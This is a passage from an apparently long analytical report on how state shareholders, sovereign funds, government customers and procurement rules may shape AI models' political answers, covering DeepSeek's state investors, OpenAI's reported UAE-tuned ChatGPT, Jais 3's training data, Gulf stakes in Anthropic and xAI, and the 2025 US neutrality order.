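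A direct holding may be more useful as a source of information. China's Company Law entitles shareholders in a company of DeepSeek's type to read board resolutions and financial reports and to ask to inspect the accounts. The limited partners in Chengli do not automatically have these rights, because they are not shareholders in DeepSeek. The fund could learn about spending on chips or data centres this way, but it would learn little from the accounts about which requests DeepSeek's models refuse.

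None of the reports on DeepSeek describes special rights like those attached to the state's 1% stake in ByteDance. However, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary based on press reports, notes that the other investors received no board seats but doesn't make clear whether the fund did. It also describes the fund's vote as a channel for decisions about computing power. If that is right, the vote is even less relevant to the models' output.

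Liang might listen to the fund for other reasons. Fortune (2026) describes it as one of the vehicles leading Beijing's AI plans, so its requests could influence him more than its votes. The fund is also free to sell its stake, and a sudden sale by a national fund could alarm other investors. Such pressure would be informal, and there is no public example of it.

### State money in the October round

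DeepSeek's second round, in October 2026, was about twice as large as its first and drew much more on state investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the backers included some of China's most powerful state institutions. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026), DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, and the state investors' share of the money rose from 2% in June to 27%. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed another 1 billion yuan.

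Those percentages imply that state investors put in roughly 28 billion yuan for a little under 5% of DeepSeek. Almost none of this money came with voting rights. As in June, the outside investors joined a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which has the same managing partner as the June one. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that Liang still owns about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly.

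According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), subsidiaries of the state-owned phone operator China Mobile and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership, and China Telecom holds 2.87%. The partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so China Mobile's economic share of the company is about 1.3%.

That is several times the National AI Industry Investment Fund's holding, which seems to have grown to about 0.39%. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Chengyan took up 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's new registered capital. The total increase was 3,471,211 yuan, so someone else took up the remaining 32,237 yuan. At the October valuation, that remainder would have cost about 1 billion yuan, which is what the fund reportedly paid.

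杨 also cites unnamed people who said that one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure, and that other investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. These accounts suggest that DeepSeek could turn down state money when it disliked the conditions, an option it did not have with the internet regulator's requirements.

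The 2% figure for June probably understates the state's part in that round. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several large state-owned banks had acquired indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund. Such stakes give the state an interest in DeepSeek's profits but no say in the company's decisions.

### State investors in Moonshot and Zhipu

DeepSeek is not unusual in having state money. Lazarus cites research by the data firm PitchBook that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the state's holdings in the leading independent developers as of August 2026, before DeepSeek's second round:

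| Developer | State share | How the state holds it | Who controls the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Directly, through the national fund | Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Through funds and partnerships | Founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Disclosed in its listing prospectus | Eight shareholders who vote together, with 30.2% |

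Moonshot's 18.1% state stake belongs to 18 government bodies, none of which is on its shareholder register. WireScreen found them by following each registered shareholder back to its owners. If a fund owned 10% of Moonshot and a city government owned half of that fund, the city would count as owning 5% of Moonshot. Someone else may manage the fund and cast its votes, so the calculation measures shares of the profits rather than control of the company.

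The national pension fund is the largest of these holders, with 7.4%. The technology site Bianews reported in July 2026 that a technology fund linked to the pension fund had just become a shareholder. Neither source names the National AI Industry Investment Fund as an investor in Moonshot.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department. Its state holdings are better documented because it had to disclose them when it listed in Hong Kong. Its investors also include city governments, such as Hangzhou's. Including the university's shares, state holdings come to 8.4%, well short of the third needed to block major decisions.

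The size of the state's share clearly does not explain how restricted the three companies' models were in the tests by Quelle and colleagues. If a larger share led to stricter political control, Moonshot's models should be the most restricted and DeepSeek's the least. But DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models were similarly restricted and Zhipu's much less so, at least in English. Three companies are too few to rule out an effect of ownership.

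The government can also influence who owns these firms without buying shares. In April 2026, according to Lazarus, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and the developer StepFun to get its approval before accepting American investment. This licensing leverage affects even companies with no state shareholder, though the instruction did not cover the content of models.

### Before the state fund invested

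DeepSeek's R1 already followed the official line when the company released it on 20 January 2025. The National AI Industry Investment Fund was established only three days earlier and did not invest in DeepSeek for another 17 months, so it could not have influenced R1's training as a shareholder.

DeepSeek's ownership records from that period are consistent with this. A company profile by Exovera (2025) lists the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en as a shareholder, and Yicai Global reports that it held 99% of DeepSeek until April 2026. Yicai Global's figures imply that people other than Liang owned nearly a quarter of DeepSeek through the partnership, so a state shareholder can't be ruled out, though none is known.

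The rules on public chatbots, which applied to DeepSeek whoever owned it, are a simpler explanation for R1's censorship than a plan to attract state investment later. Such a plan seems unlikely, since Liang had long refused outside capital and changed his mind only in 2026.

The censorship began before the fund acquired its stake, so the stake cannot have been the original cause. A shareholder could still make the censorship stricter or stop the developer from relaxing it.

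### Since June 2026

There is little evidence of such an effect so far. DeepSeek's best-documented changes since the fund invested concern its business. It is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia (Global Times, *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026). It also appointed a finance chief in September and is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai (刘, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, 2026). A listing would give the government more leverage than the fund's vote does, because the stock exchange and the securities regulator must approve it.

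DeepSeek's choice of chips is weak evidence of its models' values. The Information reported that the company doubled its target for the October round partly because Nvidia's advanced chips were getting more expensive. This suggests that DeepSeek still wanted American chips four months after the state fund bought in. Even if officials made it switch to Chinese chips, the same training data and instructions would produce much the same answers. Limits on staff travel would likewise be evidence of state control over the company, but not over its models' answers.

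Publishing model weights is closer to a value choice. In late July 2026, 虎嗅网 still described DeepSeek as the only leading Chinese developer committed entirely to open models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, outsiders could no longer run its models without the company's filter or retrain them to remove refusals, though the models' own answers would stay the same.

Refusals are the most direct test of whether the fund's investment changed DeepSeek's models, but the existing measurements are inconclusive. Quelle and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 after the fund invested, but DeepSeek had released a preview of that model in April, so much of its training came before the deal. The US government's evaluation of V4 did not cover politics. A better test would put the questions researchers used in 2025 to a model that DeepSeek trained after June 2026. It would also include a model from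 a second developer whose ownership had not changed, because new Chinese rules could make both companies' models stricter at the same time.

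## Models for the Emirati and Saudi governments

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the state usually founds the organisation that develops a model, pays for it and uses what it builds. China's national AI fund, by contrast, bought a fraction of one per cent of DeepSeek, a company that already existed. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both monarchies that ban political parties and punish criticism of the state. They also have a practical reason to want their own models, since most leading models work less well in Arabic than in English.

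### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE government

Albergotti reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said this version was meant for the country's government.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. He is also the country's national security adviser and leads its biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, owns shares in OpenAI.

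OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training, because training a new one would have cost too much. Post-training would, for instance, help the model make better use of the Emirati dialect samples in its original training text. People familiar with the project said the post-training would also accommodate the UAE's political outlook and its restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

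That is one unnamed person's account of what a customer hoped for, which is weaker evidence than a written instruction or a contract term. OpenAI was still working out the details, and the article said only that the tuned version "may" restrict some content. But the source had worked on the project, and post-training can produce the result the UAE reportedly wanted.

OpenAI's business with Abu Dhabi has since grown. A senior official told Essaid (2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*) that the partnership began early in the year. On 2 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), a text from the state news agency, describes a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to spread OpenAI's models in government,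 business and education.

Another project helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that it is already running for food imports and that officials make the final decisions. A model that checks food imports has little occasion to express a political line, unlike a model used in schools, where pupils ask about history and government.

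The state news agency's text does not mention the tuned ChatGPT, which OpenAI may have finished, dropped or included in the five-year agreement. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that OpenAI's service for processing requests inside the UAE supports only GPT-5.2, a general model. Organisations using that service therefore seem to have had the same model as customers elsewhere, although a system prompt could have changed its answers.

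### What OpenAI lets a government change

OpenAI began offering governments customised versions of ChatGPT in May 2025, through a programme called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). It promised citizens a ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture", and presented the programme as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. The UAE was an early partner, and OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

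The company explained how far such customisation could go on the day Semafor published Albergotti's story. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) makes these promises about products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as the public ChatGPT:

- Localisation may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.
- If OpenAI omits something for legal reasons, the response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself.
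- OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

The first promise has an exception, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars localisation from overriding its binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a law prohibits certain facts, OpenAI can remove them from an answer, which changes the answer's balance. In a country with broad speech laws, the main protection is therefore the notice to the user.

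A version for the government would probably fall outside these promises. OpenAI encourages developers who build products on its models to follow them, but does not require it. This would include G42 if it built an app for civil servants. The same applies to administrators of ChatGPT subscriptions for organisations, such as a ministry with its own subscription. The promises would apply if OpenAI itself offered an Emirati ChatGPT to the public.

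OpenAI argues that the consumer rules "may not make sense in all cases". This is reasonable for a ministry's drafting assistant, which should be able to present the ministry's position, as a press officer would. OpenAI also points out that users can always turn to its consumer products. A civil servant may know to do that, but a resident who asks a question on a government website may not realise that anyone has adapted the answer.

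OpenAI prohibits using any version of its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. It is unclear whether a chatbot that followed the monarchy's political line would break these rules. A tool that helps officials write speeches probably would not, but a school tutor that taught the government's view as neutral fact might count as manipulation.

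### One question under Emirati law

The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34, makes it an offence to publish material online that mocks the state, its institutions or its founding leaders, or that is meant to damage their reputation. If a user asks why human rights groups criticise the UAE's government, a full answer would mention the imprisonment of activists and the ban on political parties, as well as the government's defence of its record.

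A court might not treat such an answer as an offence, but OpenAI would have to judge the risk in advance. Like Chinese developers, it would have good reason to block more than the law requires. The table applies OpenAI's rules to four possible answers.

| Answer | Public ChatGPT | Version run by a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts, in Emirati dialect and a more formal tone | Allowed | Allowed |
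| No mention of imprisoned activists, with a notice that the law required an omission | Allowed if the law does require it | Allowed |
| The same omission without a notice | Not allowed | Discouraged, but not clearly prohibited |
| Mostly praise for the government, with the criticism dismissed as foreign interference | Not allowed | Discouraged, and prohibited if it amounts to manipulation |

The notice in the second answer is valuable because the user learns that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. Slanted answers from Chinese models carry no such warning. Albergotti describes a much blunter hypothetical restriction, in which a user who asks about gay rights is told only that the request violates local law. The censorship would be open, but the user would learn nothing about gay rights.

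The last two answers are the most relevant to the reported hope for a political line, and the ones OpenAI's consumer promises would prevent. In a ministry's version, a system prompt could produce either. OpenAI trains its models to be objective by default, but its rules let developers override that default with an explicit instruction. In March 2026 OpenAI described a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, but that too covers only its own deployments, such as ChatGPT.

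### How Jais learns about religion and rulers

Inception42, which is helping OpenAI sell its models in the UAE, also builds Jais, a family of open-weight Arabic models, with the American chip company Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the Abu Dhabi government founded.

The first version of Jais controlled political and other sensitive answers partly from outside the model. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), its chatbot was post-trained on safety examples and also used a system prompt with safety instructions, a keyword filter and separate classifiers. A third of the original training text was Arabic.

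For *Jais 2* (2026), the developers collected more than 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic text. They describe the model as "developed in the Arab world for the Arab world" and trained it specifically on subjects such as poetry, Islamic questions, cooking and the interpretation of dreams. In the introduction, they state linguistic, cultural and religious aims, but no explicitly political ones.

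*Jais 3* (November 2026) describes the model's training data in unusual detail. The developers started from K2 Horizon, a general model from MBZUAI, and trained it further on about 200 billion tokens. Natural Arabic from websites and literature made up only 19% of this text. Another 44% was translated or generated by AI, and a quarter repeated material from K2 Horizon's training.

The filter for Arabic text applied 23 rules. Most of them removed documents that were too short, too repetitive or full of website menus, and the rules on content covered adult websites and offensive words. The developers describe no rule against political criticism. Under China's approval standard, by contrast, developers must screen their sources for political risks.

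The developers also produced about 1.4 million questions and answers on the 22 members of the Arab League, including their politics and history, using an AI model to write the answers. They deleted refusals, which should make their own model more willing to discuss politics. The AI model that wrote the answers and a second model checked the facts, and the developers compared the most error-prone answers with Arabic Wikipedia. Deleting refusals would not remove slanted answers, though the fact-checking might catch some.

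Politics clearly affected the selection of one set of training examples for Jais 3. The developers wrote 10,000 questions based on Arab countries' laws and court rulings, and excluded legal questions on "sensitive political or sectarian topics". They do not define "sensitive" or report how many questions they removed. Leaving these questions out gives the model less practice in answering them, but would not teach it to refuse them.

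The safety examples might have a more direct effect, though they make up only about 0.22% of the material used to teach the model to follow instructions. The developers built most of them around mistakes by earlier Jais models and regional sensitivities about religion, national leadership and the model's own identity.

For religion and regional topics, they began with 1,761 prompts about Islam and the UAE that an earlier model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. They wrote twelve variants of each. Some were attempts to trick the model, which it should refuse. Others were harmless questions on the same subject, which it should answer, included to keep it from refusing the whole subject. An answer went into the training data only if two AI models from different families approved it. The final set had about 15,600 examples.

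The set on national leadership has about 600 examples, described as "factual questions about UAE leadership". Teaching the model to leave out criticism of the country's rulers would be censorship, but the description better fits harmless training on their correct names and titles. Still, the developers put these questions with the safety data instead of with the general questions about Arab countries, which suggests that they considered mistakes about the rulers especially risky.

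The Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that a handful of examples can be enough, so the small number here is not reassuring in itself.

An evasive answer from Jais 3 would not necessarily reflect Abu Dhabi's wishes. The developers used Zhipu's GLM-5 to translate English conversations into Arabic dialects, and Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma to write and check many of the later examples. If Jais 3 repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, the two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Qwen, would be a more likely cause than influence from G42's chairman.

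Researchers can investigate this because the developers published a copy of every Jais 3 model after each stage of training. Researchers could ask K2 Horizon and each of these copies the same questions about the rulers of the UAE, Jordan and Morocco. If criticism of the UAE's rulers disappeared only after the model learned to follow instructions, the examples from that stage would probably be the cause. Researchers could not tell from this test which examples were responsible, because the developers mixed the leadership questions with about 22 million others.

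### Falcon, K2 Think and the Saudi models

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, so the government has extensive formal power over it. However, the institute did not aim at politics when it selected data for the first Falcon models. It trained them mainly on web pages, after using a list of blocked addresses to remove adult and fraudulent sites.

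K2 Think is a step-by-step reasoning model from MBZUAI and G42. Its developers built the first version, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and post-trained it mostly on mathematics, programming and similar problems. As with Jais 3, some of its political behaviour could come from China, although the UAE paid for the project.

SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, developed the ALLaM models. HUMAIN, a company founded by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund in 2025, launched an Arabic chatbot that runs on ALLaM. It has also invested in Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Jais 3*, ALLaM's developers expanded the model's Arabic vocabulary, trained it in Arabic and English, and then adjusted it towards preferred answers. The last step could introduce a political preference.

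ALLaM differs from almost every Chinese model in this reference because a government agency made the value choices itself, without needing a board seat or a licence to influence the developer. The agency's direct role does not show which values it chose, and a government laboratory may spend most of its effort on grammar and mathematics.

Saudi law gives HUMAIN a reason to be careful about what its chatbot says. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 sets a prison term of up to five years for producing or sending online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. These terms are broad enough to cover a chatbot's criticism of the monarchy or of Islam. But the law lacks the detail of China's approval standard, so it is a poor guide to what the chatbot refuses.

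There is little independent evidence on refusals by Falcon, Jais, K2 Think, ALLaM and HUMAIN's chatbot. Noels and colleagues questioned 14 models about political figures, but none were from the Gulf. Their method, which compares refusals about people from different countries, would work well for Gulf models. They found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. A similar test could ask ALLaM about Saudi, Egyptian and French leaders, in Arabic and in English.

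Noels and colleagues point out that a model sometimes declines to answer because it does not recognise the person, especially if the model is small or the person is a minor official. A Gulf model should know its own country's leaders well, so frequent refusals to answer questions about only those leaders would be much stronger evidence of censorship.

### When does local adaptation become censorship?

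More than 400 million people use Arabic daily, and general models serve them less well than English speakers. *Jais 3* cites a test of knowledge and reasoning on which Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 14.7 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 6.9 points lower. With further training, the Jais 3 models score between 9 and 35 points higher in Arabic than the K2 Horizon models they started from.

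Methods that ignore local culture can also do damage without any political intent. An early version of the Jais 3 filter rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. The filter checked that a document was normal prose by looking for common Arabic words, but it could not recognise them in text with full vowel marks. Without a correction, the model would have learned much less from one of Islam's main sources.

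Law is another reason to adapt models. A Saudi user who asks about inheritance needs an answer based on Saudi law, which follows Islamic rules. A foreign company also can't simply ignore the speech laws of a country where it has staff and data centres. If OpenAI refused every legal restriction, the government might block ChatGPT, and users would lose the many answers that no law restricts.

Developers can present political obedience as a matter of "culture" or "safety". *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how appropriate models' answers are in Arab cultures, includes political, cultural and religious contexts in its definition of unsafe topics. A developer who used such a definition to decide what a model should avoid could remove criticism of a ruler along with insults to a religion.

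*FanarGuard* (2025), a filter for Arabic models from neighbouring Qatar, rates answers on their respect for Islamic teachings and regional norms. An answer that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms" gets only a mixed rating. OpenAI's rules would normally favour such a balanced answer on a moral question. A model trained to score well on a scale like FanarGuard's would learn to side with regional norms.

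A model can respect a culture without such deference. OpenAI's Model Spec uses the example of the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The recommended answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. OpenAI rejects an answer that simply calls for modern courts to replace them. A model could discuss the Gulf monarchies in the same way, describing their popular support and achievements alongside their treatment of critics.

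Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and dissidents can share open-weight models small enough to run on a phone. This is plausible for people looking for forbidden information. It applies less to pupils and civil servants who use the model their government provides and have no particular reason to doubt its answers.

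## Gulf sovereign funds as shareholders in American labs

The Gulf states that pay for their own models also own shares in American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, holds shares in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has invested in xAI. These holdings are small and other people control the companies, so any influence over a model would probably depend on a developer's wish to keep its investors happy.

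### The stakes and their votes

MGX's founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX has invested in OpenAI six times, most recently when it co-led a $122 billion funding round. The table lists the main Gulf investments in the three companies.

| Investor | Company | Known investments | Amount |
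|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Six, including the $122 billion round in 2026 | Not disclosed |
| MGX | Anthropic | An earlier stake, then February, May and November 2026 | Not disclosed; paper profit of about $20 billion |
| MGX | xAI | Includes the $20 billion round in January 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Mubadala affiliate | Anthropic | March 2024, from another shareholder | $500 million |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Not disclosed |
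| QIA | xAI | Includes the January 2026 round | Not disclosed |
| HUMAIN | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |

When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the xAI investors' shares became shares in SpaceX, a much larger company.

MGX owns more than about 1.1% of Anthropic, judging by its paper profit on the shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, it was worth about $1.76 trillion. MGX's shares must be worth more than the $20 billion they have gained, which is about 1.1% of that total. MGX is one of the largest institutional investors in Anthropic, leaving aside founders and strategic shareholders, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Two of the strategic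 shareholders, Amazon and Google, were expected to hold far more after the listing, at 14.7% and 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Neither Anthropic's announcements of its 2026 funding rounds nor QIA's February statement (QIA, 2026) mentions a board seat, a board observer or special access to information for MGX or QIA. In its statement, QIA calls itself a long-term investor that provides "patient capital".

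The voting rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before listing, leave outside shareholders little power:

- A company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors.
- Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, carry one vote each.
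- Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google, generally carry no votes.

MGX probably holds Class A shares, since it is a financial investor. If Amazon and Google owned all the non-voting shares, each 1% of Anthropic's capital held in Class A shares would carry about 0.7% of the general vote. The founders could outvote MGX even if every other shareholder voted with it.

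Investors in the other two companies are in a similar position. Musk controls SpaceX, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors under a structure adopted in October 2025.

### Anthropic's change of position

In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 7.84% stake in Anthropic to repay customers. Sovereign wealth funds were among the possible buyers, but Anthropic had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which summarises a CNBC report. The reason was national security, and the founders could reject buyers although they were not running the sale (The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*).

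The objection did not cover the whole Gulf. In March 2024 FTX agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for about $880 million. The largest buyer, an affiliate of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, paid $500 million (New Era's *Bankrupt FTX sells stake in hot AI start-up*) for about 3% of Anthropic. The money went to FTX, so Abu Dhabi became a shareholder without making Anthropic dependent on it for funds.

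In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by Wired that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he admitted this would "enrich dictators". He said he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business. A year earlier, he had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

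His main reason was money. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and said that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He also blamed a "race to the bottom" among AI companies. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) notes that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined President Trump's tour of the Middle East that May, while Anthropic was absent.

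Amodei proposed to keep the investments "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. But he wrote that an "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could still give them "some soft power" and make their requests harder to resist. He also worried that the largest sums might be difficult to get without concessions.

Less than two months later, QIA joined a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". That is fair if it means money paid directly to Anthropic, since Mubadala's affiliate had paid FTX instead. In February 2026, QIA invested again in a $30 billion round that MGX co-led with four other firms. Both funds joined the $65 billion round in May (Zawya for QIA;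 Anthropic, 2026, for MGX), and MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

The public terms of these deals are consistent with Amodei's limits, but those limits were only his stated intentions, and outsiders cannot check whether the investors made private requests. Listing on the stock market has weakened Anthropic's ability to choose its shareholders. In 2024 the founders could reject a Saudi buyer, but a Saudi fund can now buy a small stake on the market.

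### Influence without votes

Amodei's worry about soft power depends on several assumptions. An AI developer needs to raise money repeatedly, and a fund that dislikes its behaviour can decline to invest in the next round. The developer's managers therefore avoid offending the fund's government, and their caution eventually affects the model's answers. If any of these assumptions is false, the shareholding does not affect the model in this way.

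Anthropic clearly needed new capital in July 2025. Its next three funding rounds, between September 2025 and May 2026, came to $108 billion, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The listing and a private sale of shares then brought in another $107 billion, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, Gulf News reported.

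Anthropic may still need more capital. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. But Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so it depends less on any single fund than it did when Amodei wrote his memo. The argument about dependence applies better to OpenAI, which was still preparing for a possible listing in October and has repeatedly returned to MGX for money.

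A fund's refusal to invest would hurt a developer only if the developer could not easily replace the money. Anthropic named 37 investors in its February round besides Microsoft and Nvidia, and most were American. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, was one of the round's two leaders. Anthropic's May round was more than twice as large, even though MGX was no longer among the leaders or co-leaders.

MGX could make a more serious threat by moving its money to one of Anthropic's rivals, since it already backs two of them, but it would then be helping a competitor of a company in which it has a large stake. The Gulf states also may not act together. The UAE and Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and a chatbot's criticism of Qatar would not necessarily offend Abu Dhabi.

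Investors can also attach conditions to funding openly. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from documents filed with the S-1 that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. That condition gives Anthropic a reason to sell more, regardless of what Claude says about Google's home country.

The best evidence that managers might hold back to avoid displeasing investors is a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that investors would become harder to resist. The prediction is credible in one respect, because he was arguing for the investment and had no reason to exaggerate its dangers. But it is only a prediction, and there is no public example of MGX or QIA asking Anthropic to change Claude.

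OpenAI's work on a ChatGPT for the UAE government is the nearest thing to such a request, but the effect of owning shares is hard to isolate in this case. G42, OpenAI's partner in the project, is also a founding partner of MGX, whose investment in OpenAI may have helped the two sides do business. Still, a government that orders a customised chatbot can ask for a political line whether or not it owns shares in the supplier.

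A company that wanted to please a Gulf investor would have easier options than retraining its model. Its executives could avoid criticising the investor's government in public or soften their position on chip exports to the region. Changing a model's answers would involve engineers, graders and testers, any of whom might object. Amodei's message to staff reached a journalist, and an instruction to protect an investor's government from criticism could easily leak too.

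### No measured effect on answers

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an American model's answers about a Gulf state changed after that state's fund invested in the lab. Researchers could use the methods from studies of Chinese models, but they would need versions of the same American model from before and after the investment, as well as a comparison country.

QIA first invested in Anthropic in September 2025. Researchers could ask versions of Claude from before and after that date the same questions about Qatar, such as how the country treats migrant workers and whether its citizens can replace their ruler. For comparison, they could ask similar questions about Saudi Arabia, whose government has no known investment in Anthropic.

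Suppose the share of answers that included well-documented criticism fell from 90% to 80% for Qatar and from 90% to 83% for Saudi Arabia over the same period. A general change in Claude would probably explain seven points of Qatar's ten-point drop, and only the remaining three might be connected with QIA. To distinguish a three-point difference from chance, the researchers would need about 2,100 independent answers for each country and each version.

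A comparison with xAI's Grok would also help, because HUMAIN invested in xAI. If Saudi money affected Grok, it should have become gentler towards Saudi Arabia after February 2026, while Claude should not have. The researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as changes to Grok's system prompt, and they would need access to the older models, which developers eventually withdraw.

### Data centres and government contracts

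A shareholder with one or two per cent of a company, no special rights and dozens of fellow investors has little leverage. Gulf governments have more leverage over companies that build data centres on their territory or sell to their ministries.

The host government controls a data centre's land, permits and much of its electricity supply, and the owner cannot move the building if relations worsen. OpenAI is a partner in a data centre project in the UAE, and MGX has also backed OpenAI's $500 billion data centre programme in the United States. HUMAIN and xAI announced plans in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN could have more influence over xAI than its small shareholding alone would give it.

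This leverage has limits. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. American companies now have another reason to keep essential computing elsewhere. The Gulf governments also need American chips, so they could lose a great deal in a serious dispute.

Anthropic seems less exposed. The new computing capacity it announced in May comes from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. Amazon and Google are also its two biggest strategic shareholders, and losing either as a supplier would do far more immediate damage than losing MGX as an investor.

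Government contracts can affect a model more directly because the customer pays for a particular product and can specify how it should behave. Abu Dhabi can influence OpenAI as an investor, as a host for data centres and, through the company's agreement with Inception42, as a customer. If ChatGPT became more favourable to the UAE only in the versions sold there, that would suggest the contracts were the cause. It would be much harder to explain the change if it appeared in every country.

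## US purchasing rules on political neutrality

Since 2025 the United States government has required political neutrality in the AI models it buys. President Donald Trump signed the executive order that set this requirement, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July. The order does not restrict what developers sell to the public, but it can still affect public models, because a developer may find it easier to change one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate one for the government.

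### The July 2025 order

Agencies may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

1. **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

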